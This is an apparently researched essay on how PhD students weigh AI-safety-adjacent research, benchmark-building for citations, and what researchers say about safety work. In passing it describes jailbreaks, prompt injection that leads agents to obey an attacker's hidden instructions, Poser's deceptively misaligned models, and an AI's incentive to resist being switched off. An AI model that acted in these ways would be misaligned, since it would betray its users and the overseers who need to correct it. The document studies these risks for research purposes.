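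If the chance of a safety job is 50%, core safety scores 6 on average, the adjacent topic 6.5 and the unrelated topic 5.5. The adjacent topic has the highest average when the chance is between 33% and 57%. The unrelated topic has the highest average below that range, and core safety has the highest above it. A student who mainly wants to avoid a bad result might choose the adjacent topic over a wider range, because it never scores below 6.

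Small changes to the table's assumptions can remove the adjacent topic's advantage. If the adjacent topic scores 5 instead of 7 when a safety job appears, it never has the highest average. The table also assumes that the topic does not affect the chance of getting a safety job. If that chance is 50% with an adjacent thesis, core safety becomes the better choice if it raises the chance above 56%. It might well do so, since safety employers prefer people they or their colleagues have worked with.

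### Safety scores that rise with capability

The hedge works only if the adjacent topic helps safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this by asking whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If they do, companies will raise the scores anyway by building more capable models, and can then present ordinary progress as safety progress, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

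The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capabilities score. The researchers then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

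A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with plain accuracy as the measure of capability for image models and calibration:

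| Area | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Unaltered photographs that confuse image models | 97.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Images that an algorithm altered to cause mistakes | −41.8% |
| Adversarial robustness | Text questions that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Adversarial robustness | Human-written prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
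| Uncertainty | Brier score, language models | 95.5% |
| Uncertainty | Root mean square calibration error, language models | 20.1% |
| Fairness | Stereotypes in ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Fairness | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Language-model evaluation | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Language-model evaluation | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
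| Language-model evaluation | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it measures safety well. The chat models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may have changed.

### Adversarial robustness

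Researchers in adversarial robustness try to protect models from inputs designed to make them fail. Work on image models produces clear results that suit a conference paper. Researchers limit how much an attacker can change each pixel, for example to 8 parts in 255, and report how often the model still classifies the image correctly.

One safety argument is that someone who can fool a model may be able to make it help with a crime or a weapon. Another is that an AI agent trained on scores from a second network could learn to exploit any weaknesses in that network and score well without doing what people want.

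The field has since moved to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that problems there are harder to define, solve and evaluate. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, but that model can be wrong or be vulnerable to attack itself. People still find stronger attacks by hand than algorithms do. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.

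Robustness is therefore closer to the work of company safety teams than it used to be, but it has lost some of the clear measurement that made it easy to publish. The low correlations for jailbreaks suggest that making models more capable will not solve the problem by itself. The topic still has support in both companies and universities, since *Position* has two authors at Anthropic and two at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

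### Interpretability

Interpretability has had an academic audience for years. ACL, a leading language processing conference, added a track for it in 2020. Researchers can strengthen a paper by testing their explanation of a model's behavior, for example by changing the part of the model they think is responsible and checking that the output changes as expected. Safety researchers hope that people could look inside a model and notice that it was deceiving them, even if its answers seemed fine.

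In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored interpretability 8 out of 10 for its help in preventing human extinction and similar disasters. He called it a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move". He scored its neglect at 6 out of 10 and expected this to fall to 2 by 2030, because companies would need interpretability for their own products. His scores are subjective, but Silva's count confirms that interpretability is now a popular topic.

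Universities and safety employers both work on mechanistic interpretability. The term originally meant working out the steps a model computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research as well as from MIT, Harvard and Northeastern University.

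Mechanistic interpretability has a less secure standing within safety. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided", and that Google DeepMind has announced it is effectively pulling back from some of its work in the area. Ren and colleagues could not test the topic because it had no well-established benchmarks. Some interpretability work also falls outside the Future of Life Institute's strict definition of safety research.

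### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a 70% probability. Out-of-distribution detection is the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data. Researchers in both areas can publish by beating earlier methods on standard datasets. Their work could also improve safety, because a system that detects its own uncertainty could stop and ask a person.

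The choice of measure matters a great deal because some measures of calibration also depend on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer, while another is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a root mean square calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, in this case adds accuracy × (1 − accuracy) to the calibration error, which gives about 0.05 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. The first model's score is five times better only because the model is more accurate.

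On that measure, chat models were worse calibrated than the base models behind them, so calibration still needs work. Critch was less hopeful about a related topic, keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He rated it 1 out of 10 for preventing extreme disasters, partly because companies already need it to sell products.

It is unclear how much conferences value these topics in 2026, because Silva's count leaves out most robustness work. Language models have made out-of-distribution detection harder to define. Their training data covers much of the internet and companies rarely publish it, so an outside researcher often cannot tell whether an input is new to the model.

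### Fairness and privacy

Fairness researchers test whether a system treats groups of people differently and try to reduce any difference. They can publish at the main conferences or at specialist ones such as FAccT. Critch gave fairness 6 out of 10. He argues that when researchers show that companies can meet a public demand, such as fair treatment, companies find it harder to call regulation impossible. He thought the field had become much less neglected between 2015 and 2020.

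A fairness thesis may still be a poor route into safety jobs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to label 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics (which includes fairness) or mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed, and 83.1% of coauthor collaborations were between researchers in the same community. A student in fairness would therefore seldom work with someone who could recommend them to a safety team.

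The divide may be narrower than this suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched both sets of keywords. The network also leaves out everyone with only one paper, a group that probably includes many students.

Privacy research connects more directly to safety through unlearning, which means making a trained model lose particular information. Researchers can use it to remove personal data or knowledge of how to make weapons. The second use becomes more important as models improve, because they know more that could help an attacker. But an attacker with a copy of the model can retrain it, and Rando and colleagues report that such retraining has helped break many recent defences.

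### Testing language models

A conference paper on evaluation typically presents a new test and compares many models on it, and a widely used test can bring its authors many citations. Safety tests aim to find dangerous abilities or behaviour before a company releases a model, so a more capable model can get a worse result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may do worse than the much older GPT-2 because the older model could not help design a weapon.

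Evaluation gives students the experience with large models that company safety teams want. But tests with the same label often rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the model rankings from 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same general ability tended to agree, while tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other tests of the same concept. The paper does not treat this as proof of bad tests, because a concept like bias may have several separate parts.

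The field is also crowded. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between what the benchmarks measured and what their authors claimed about risk. Yet very few of the safety papers in Silva's count were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. A student could publish several papers on evaluation without working on the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk.

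### How adjacent work drifts

The main objection to hedging is that the topic gradually becomes whatever is easiest to publish. Suppose a student wants to know whether a language model ever says things it internally represents as false. There is no standard test for this, so a reviewer asks for results on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. The student adds them, notices that a change in training raises the score, and writes the next paper about that change. By the third paper, the student is making models more accurate, which companies would have done anyway.

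A student could guard against this by testing every method on the same model and checking that its general ability doesn't change. Making a model safer in this way would be useful even if the benchmark tracked capability across different models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such rules. Early work on image models' robustness to blur and other corruption used measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers switched to measures that did not.

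Drift can also affect what students believe about their work. In an email that the recipient posted as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, Critch worries that people who enter general AI research out of concern for safety will feel pressure to pretend, even to themselves, that their work is relevant. He compares them to environmentalists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree and say they are working on climate change. A department full of such people could create a false sense of security.

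Critch leaves room for ordinary research. He advises students to spend the first part of a doctorate learning whatever will help them understand safety, without claiming that the results will help anyone else, and to start contributing to safety once they are ready. A paper chosen to serve both safety and an ordinary career would then need no safety justification. But a student who follows this advice may find it hard to change topics later.

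One commenter doubted that safety research is so easy to separate from ordinary research. Teaching models to learn from fewer examples looks like a way to make AI more capable, but it might also help a system learn what people value. Correlations can't settle this kind of disagreement because they are measured on existing tests and don't show what a method might later make possible.

### What adjacent work can contribute

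Adjacent research teaches skills that safety work needs. One reply to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* says that a doctorate trains students to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. It adds that safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring often lacks these practices. A student can learn all three while working on a robustness paper.

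Adjacent topics have also helped safety researchers reach people who would have ignored arguments about extinction. Hendrycks says he and his coauthors wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper presented safety as a set of machine learning problems, including familiar ones such as adversarial robustness.

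Some work that began without any concern about catastrophe later became useful to safety researchers. By 2016, language processing researchers were training probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal state, to study grammar, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability now use them too. *AI safety technical research career review*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, says that much current academic work could help prevent a catastrophe even though nobody labels it that way. These are examples of success, so they do not show how often work on adjacent topics turns out to matter for safety.

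### When the safety label helps a career

The best-documented case of academics adopting a term from the safety community is "mechanistic interpretability." According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from methods that highlight important pixels. People worried about existential risk then applied the idea to language models. They mostly shared their results on forums and chat servers, and few knew that language processing researchers had spent years on similar questions.

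The newcomers began publishing at conferences in 2023. Many established researchers then adopted the newcomers' term, "mechanistic interpretability", for their own work, despite the complaints about reinvented methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They note that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, had given millions of dollars in grants for such research. The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk over meals. A Cornell Tech professor had observed that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, so a professor who used the term might attract more of them.

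The term "mechanistic interpretability" now has at least four meanings. The narrowest technical meaning covers only research that identifies causes inside a model, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to work by people from the safety-linked community, or to all interpretability research. A student could therefore call a thesis mechanistic without changing its experiments.

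Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on papers, social media posts and their own knowledge of the field, and did not survey anyone about their motives. Their account is plausible, but *Mechanistic?* cannot show how many people changed their research and how many only changed its name. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) disputes that the change was widespread, saying that academia has not broadly adopted the term.

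The same incentives may apply to safety research in general. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to appeal to funders, though they did not measure how often this happens. Demand for a way into the field has also grown, with applications to MATS rising about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The growing share of conference papers on safety by people with no link to a safety organisation could reflect real interest, relabelling of ordinary work, or both.

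As safety becomes more popular, students have less need to hedge. Suppose mainstream employers come to value core safety research, so that its score in the illustrative table rises from 2 to 6 when only mainstream jobs are available. Core safety then beats the adjacent topic if there is any chance of a safety job, and beats the unrelated topic if that chance is above 22%. Students who care little about safety can even hedge in the opposite direction, by adding a safety label to an ordinary topic in case it attracts an advisor, a grant or a job.

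This could help students who do care, because more professors would be willing to supervise them. But these students would also face more competition, and employers would learn less from the word "safety" on a CV. The popularity may not last. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that safety researchers could turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its generous funding with them. A student who had learned to run careful experiments on language models could then move to another topic more easily than one who had relied mainly on the label.

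## Building benchmarks and datasets as a route to citations

A student who has chosen a topic still has to decide what kind of paper to write. A method paper proposes a new way of doing something, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A benchmark paper gives other researchers a test of how well such methods work, usually a set of tasks with code that scores the answers. A dataset paper supplies data for training or testing.

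Some of the best-known papers by people concerned about AI safety are benchmarks. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ACL 2022 Paper* (2026) ranks TruthfulQA first among that year's ACL papers, based on citations in research papers and patents. Its *Most Influential ICLR 2021 Paper* (2026) ranks MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fourth at ICLR. Both are exceptional. The evidence on ordinary benchmarks comes from one statistical study of safety benchmarks, a few studies of neighbouring fields, and publications by funders and prize-givers.

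### Why a test collects citations

Researchers who report a score on a benchmark normally cite the paper that introduced it. They cite an earlier method only if they build on it or compare their work with it, and they usually have many to choose from.

Suppose 100 papers a year study the same problem. Each uses three of the five available benchmarks and compares its method with five of 50 earlier ones. The average benchmark gains 60 citations that year (100 × 3 ÷ 5), while the average method gains 10 (100 × 5 ÷ 50). The average benchmark gains more here only because there are so few of them. With 30 benchmarks, the average would also be 10.

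Citation counts also vary widely around the average. If all 100 papers used the same three benchmarks, those three would gain 100 citations each and the others none. Something similar happens in neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way the brain processes signals. *LAND* (2026) finds that most papers in that field cite only a small subset of the available datasets.

### From an idea to a company's model report

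*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat falsehoods learned from human writing. A student with an idea like this first has to turn it into questions whose answers other people will accept. This costs little money, but it can take weeks of reading and trying out questions, and another group may release a similar test before the student finishes.

Collecting the data takes longer. TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. If each question took 20 minutes to write and check, the set would take about 272 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Questions that only specialists can write cost more. The Center for AI Safety has run a competition that paid people for individual questions, with prize money from the data company Scale AI.

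The student then has to show that the test is neither too easy nor impossible. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, which left a gap that other researchers could try to close.

Running short questions through a model is cheap, but testing AI agents can be expensive. Cybench, for example, has 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Testing eight models three times on each exercise would take 960 runs and cost $1,920 at an assumed $2 a run.

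Researchers who release a benchmark's code often do it badly. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 39% had code that ran without changes. The most common problems were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. When the code could be made to run, experienced testers took about two hours on average to set it up and run it.

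Fixing these problems may be worth a student's time. Benchmarks with code that ran unchanged had significantly more citations per day than those with no available code, while benchmarks whose code needed changes did not. Tidy code made no detectable difference to citations. The student also has to decide what is safe to publish. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses from successfully jailbroken models in the public files of one popular benchmark. Only 6% of the benchmarks had suitable ethical guidance alongside their code.

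Companies may then start reporting scores on the benchmark when they release a model. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. A student can do little to bring this about beyond making the benchmark easy to run and answering questions from people who try it.

Most benchmarks also take several people to build. TruthfulQA has three authors, and MMLU has seven from four universities. A law student created Cybench with a team of computer science students and guidance from three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists, has hundreds of authors. A student may get a lot of credit for leading such a project but will get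 very little for contributing one question.

### Do benchmarks really get more citations?

Chu and colleagues compared their 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three subjects: jailbreaks, hallucination (a model making things up) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads). They found no significant difference in citations between the two groups after excluding self-citations.

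They measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen benchmark has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from the other group, minus the chance that it has fewer. The result was 0.13 in favour of benchmarks, which means that, ignoring ties, the benchmark would have more citations about 56.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 47% to 66%, so benchmarks could still have a moderate advantage. Benchmarks were clearly ahead in stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. The benchmark would have more stars about 67% of the time.

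The comparison may underrate benchmarks. Chu and colleagues believe they found every benchmark that met their criteria, but they took the other papers from four curated reading lists, which probably leave out many obscure papers. A student choosing between a benchmark and a method cannot know whether the method would make such a list.

In software engineering, however, *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that papers presenting data typically had lower average and median citation counts than other papers at the same conference.

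Nobody seems to have published the median citation count for papers in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which would be the most useful figure for a student. The conference set up the track in 2021 for work that often did not fit among papers on algorithms. The track accepted 174 papers in its first year, of which about 55% introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both (NeurIPS, 2021). In 2025, it received 1,995 submissions.

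With so many new benchmarks, reviewers may struggle to tell which will matter. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports that review scores for datasets and benchmarks tended to be higher and closer together than those in the main track, partly because a dataset is rarely technically wrong and its value is a matter of judgement.

### The largest counts and how soon they arrive

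A successful benchmark can get far more citations than an ordinary paper. In data published in February 2026, Akhtar and colleagues recorded 2,398 citations for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems from 2021, and 1,180 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counts more than six million citations to 60,406 papers at seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The mean is about 100 per paper, and the median is probably much lower because a few papers get so many.

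Citation counts from different databases are hard to compare. Scinapse, a search engine for research papers, showed only 138 citations for Lin and colleagues' benchmark in December 2025, even though Paper Digest ranks it first among papers from its conference. Scinapse may be missing many citations to the preprint.

Citations can also come too late for a student's job search. ARC, a set of school science questions released in March 2018, is now a standard test for language models, but it had only 58 citations after 20 months, according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020). A student who released a benchmark in the fourth year of a doctorate might have a similar number when applying for jobs. Most methods papers would not have more in that time. *APRES* (2026) looked at 26,707 recent submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS and found an average of 2.07 "influential" citations per submission,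 a count that leaves out passing mentions.

Well-known coauthors may help a benchmark get noticed. Chu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a benchmark's citations and the highest h-index among its authors. A researcher's h-index rises as they publish more widely cited papers. Famous researchers may attract attention, do better work or choose more popular subjects, and the study cannot separate these explanations. A student with a little-known advisor should probably expect fewer citations than the famous examples suggest.

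### What happened to the authors

Dan Hendrycks is the clearest example of a researcher who built a career partly on benchmarks. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he led the work on *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MMLU. The test covers 57 subjects, and most models of the time did little better than guessing. He also helped create MATH and ImageNet-C, which tests whether image models can handle blur and other corruption.

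Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety rather than working as a professor. According to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, he became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Two of his MMLU coauthors, Mantas Mazeika and Steven Basart, have continued to build benchmarks with him. The publication database DBLP credits all three with the Remote Labor Index, an October 2025 test of how much remote work AI can automate.

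But Hendrycks also developed successful methods. Another profile, SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, credits him with GELU, a formula inside neural networks that BERT and GPT-3 both used, and with the main baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A baseline is a simple method that later researchers try to beat, so it collects citations much as a benchmark does. It is therefore hard to say how much of his career he owes to benchmarks.

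A little evidence comes from other fields. *Impact, Attention, Influence* (2023) compares the five most cited and five least cited datasets for self-driving cars whose latest release was in 2019. It suggests that a successful dataset can help its creators' careers, since some of them became professors. With only ten datasets, the comparison is weak, and the people who built the successful ones may have been strong candidates anyway. These accounts also leave out students whose benchmarks nobody used. A better study would compare everyone who published a benchmark in a given year with researchers who published method papers at the same conference.

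### Prizes and grants

A student can sometimes get paid for a safety benchmark. In April 2025, the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 in prizes funded by Schmidt Sciences. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, according to the SafeBench section of the Center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. With nearly 100 submissions, the average entry could expect about $2,500, or roughly two weeks of a $59,000 stipend, so the prizes were worth much more as recognition than as funding for the work.

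Cybench and AgentDojo were two of the three top winners. AgentDojo tests whether agents can do their work without obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. Invariant Labs, a company that developed it with ETH Zurich, says the team had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024. A student who enters a finished paper in such a competition may therefore gain a second reward for little extra work.

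Grants can fund a benchmark before it is built. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, asked for tests of how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 in March 2024 for a test of office and software work on the web, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the record. It also gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a test of software engineering.

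Coefficient Giving reports that the funder spent $2 million on other research into the effects of language models through a companion call for proposals before closing it in May 2024. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* explains that Open Philanthropy later offered $200,000 to $5 million per project for harder tests relevant to global catastrophes and for better evaluation methods.

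Professors led both university projects, so students would probably join them as research assistants. It is debatable how much such tests help safety. They can warn people about what agents will soon be able to do, but they also give developers a target for making agents more capable.

### Building what is easy to score

Students who want their benchmark to be widely adopted may favour tests that a computer can mark. Different researchers can run a multiple-choice test on the same model and get the same score within minutes. A test of whether an agent gave sound legal advice might need a lawyer to read every answer. Few other groups would pay for that, so the test would probably receive fewer citations even if it measured something more important.

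Open Philanthropy said in its call for agent benchmarks that almost none of the existing ones covered the difficult, open-ended tasks of most professions. Safety competitions may also favour simple scoring. The SafeBench judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easily people could evaluate the measurements. A test that nobody can score is useless, but the last criterion might lead a student to drop the hardest part of the problem.

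A benchmark that is easy to score can also measure the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly tracked general ability. A student could earn hundreds of citations for such a benchmark without making it easier to tell whether a model is safe.

### When models reach the top of the scale

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues measured this by dividing the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores converge.

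The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH. This gap of 1 percentage point had an estimated uncertainty of 3.38 points, so R, the gap divided by its uncertainty, was 0.296 and the index was about 0.92. In the original MATH paper, GPT-2 scored 6.9%. The best score on GPQA's hardest set of questions rose from 38.8% to 87.7% in about two years.

Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% did. These counts depend on how the researchers handled uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions in each test, so a test of 500 questions was treated as if it had about 22. When they used the actual number instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed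 in the same saturation band, out of five, although their ranking changed little.

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to last longer. When it came out in January 2025, the best models answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly. Akhtar and colleagues later found a gap of 11.4 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models, which gave the exam a low saturation index of 0.22. With 2,500 questions, those figures are consistent with a top score of about 38%. Newer models have come out since, so the exam may now be closer to saturation.

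Saturation probably does little harm to the author of a widely used benchmark. Models have almost solved MATH, but its authors keep its 2,398 citations, and researchers who build a harder test usually cite the one it is meant to replace. Five of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are variants of MMLU, such as MMLU-Pro and Global-MMLU. After accounting for age, they found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation. However, they were testing whether popular benchmarks saturate faster, and did not measure whether citations slow down after saturation.

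The risk is greater for a student whose benchmark saturates before anyone adopts it. A year spent writing questions would then produce one paper and few citations, and a student who had planned to spend the rest of the thesis raising scores on it would need a new plan. Other researchers also look for mistakes in popular benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Correcting such faults can take up an author's time long after the paper has appeared.

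### Measurement as safety work

Building a benchmark can be useful safety research even if the student mainly wants citations. A company that promises to restrict a model once it can carry out serious cyberattacks needs a way to tell when the model can do so. According to the Center for AI Safety, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic have used Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to evaluate frontier models. A student's thesis project can therefore reach people who decide how to handle a new model. The center does not say whether a Cybench score has ever changed such a decision.

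Saturation means something different for a test of dangerous abilities. A low score on a hard hacking test gives some reassurance that a model could not carry out a serious attack. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the results show that models have the ability being tested, but the test no longer provides reassurance, and companies and governments need a harder one.

Benchmarks can also make a neglected problem easier for other students to study. Poser, one of the SafeBench winners, contains 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model is consistently well behaved and the other is deceptively misaligned, and researchers must tell them apart using only their internals. Conference papers on deception are scarce, perhaps partly because progress is hard to measure. With a test like Poser, a student whose advisor knows little about safety could try a new detection method, compare it with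 earlier ones and write an ordinary machine learning paper.

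## What researchers say about why they do or do not work on safety

Employers, advisors and conferences all give students reasons to avoid some safety problems. Students and professors may also avoid safety work because they don't think AI is dangerous or don't see what they could do about it. The most detailed evidence about their views comes from 97 interviews in early 2022, mostly with people who had submitted papers to top-tier conferences, and from a survey of 111 people published in January 2025. Both dealt much more with the risk from AI than with careers.

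### The 2022 interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, conducted the interviews in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. More than half were PhD students (38), postdocs (8) or assistant professors (10).

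Gates's emails offered payment and described a study of how active researchers saw AI and its future, without mentioning safety. Gates later recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, and thought those who agreed tended to be sociable, keen to help or interested in the money, and to have time to spare. The interviewees therefore can't be assumed to be typical of conference authors, despite the random selection.

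Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments that such systems could be dangerous. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, in various wordings such as "What would motivate you to work on this?"

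An assistant did most of the work of tagging common answers in the transcripts, and Gates checked only some of the tags. These are some of the counts:

| What interviewees said | Number who said it | Number who responded on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Never called the first argument valid | 40 | 95 |
| Never called the second argument valid | 36 | 91 |
| Advanced AI will never exist (at some point in the conversation) | 30 | 96 |
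| Would not work on alignment | 35 | 55 |
| Misuse of AI is a bigger problem | 17 | 29 |
| Other large-scale risks are more dangerous | 11 | 29 |
| Machine learning focuses too much on benchmarks or performance | 6 | No set question |

Interviewees expressed doubts about the risk far more often than they complained about what the field rewards. But they had many more chances to express doubts, because Gates asked nearly everyone about the two arguments. Gates dropped a question about what motivated their work after the early interviews, and only 22 people answered it.

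### Who said they would work on alignment

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, reports that three interviewees already worked on alignment, 13 were interested and 35 were not. (The document is dated 2022, but Gates posted it in February 2023.) The researchers counted at least five of the 35 as not interested because they said they already worked on nearer-term safety, which could mean robustness, privacy or fairness.

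Nearly all of the 13 said that to work on the problem, they would need to learn more about it or have a more specific research question or some incentive. The summary in *Interviews* groups these answers together, so it doesn't show how many people said they needed an incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions, would want to see examples of the problem in current systems, or were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

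Gates suspected that many people had interpreted the question more narrowly, as asking whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. A student whose grant covered something else might say no even if they found the arguments convincing. Some interviewees also took "alignment" to mean ethics.

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the others may have become more worried, and some may simply have found the discussion interesting.

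Of the 13 people interested in alignment work, 11 answered the question about whether they had done anything new, and none of them had. Among those who had said no to alignment work, 25% reported something new. If the interested people had been just as likely to act, there would be about a 4% chance that none of the 11 did. The group was small, the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards, and a "new action" could have been as minor as telling a colleague. Still, the pattern suggests that people who express interest during a conversation may not change their research.

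### Disbelief in the risk

Some researchers avoid safety because they do not believe in the danger. Of the 21 interviewees who said only that advanced AI would never exist, none expressed interest in alignment. Of the 45 who thought it would exist and gave a classifiable answer, 16 were interested in alignment or already working on it. The comparison is limited because only five of the 21 gave an answer about their interest. Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the premise, to avoid frustrating them.

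People who accepted the first argument were about as likely to be interested in alignment work as people who did not. Among those who answered the question about alignment work, 12 of the 37 who had accepted the argument (32%) were interested or already working on it, and 4 of the 13 who had not accepted it (31%) were interested. Gates probably asked the question of the more receptive people among those who had not accepted the argument, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

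Even so, 25 people agreed that highly intelligent systems could be dangerous in this way but either did not want to work on the problem or worked only on nearer-term safety, so disbelief in the argument cannot explain their choice. Interviewees' views could also change quickly. Nine of the 30 who said advanced AI would never exist also estimated, in the same conversation, when it might arrive.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI researchers and engineers about their beliefs and how well they knew safety concepts. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, and about 100 were PhD students in machine learning. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through the Cambridge fellowship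 that supported the study.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are five of them:

| Statement, slightly shortened | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
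| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements (77% + 43% − 100%). Someone can think that others exaggerate the risk and still want researchers to take it seriously. Either answer alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a person would support safety research, and an even poorer one to whether they would do any.

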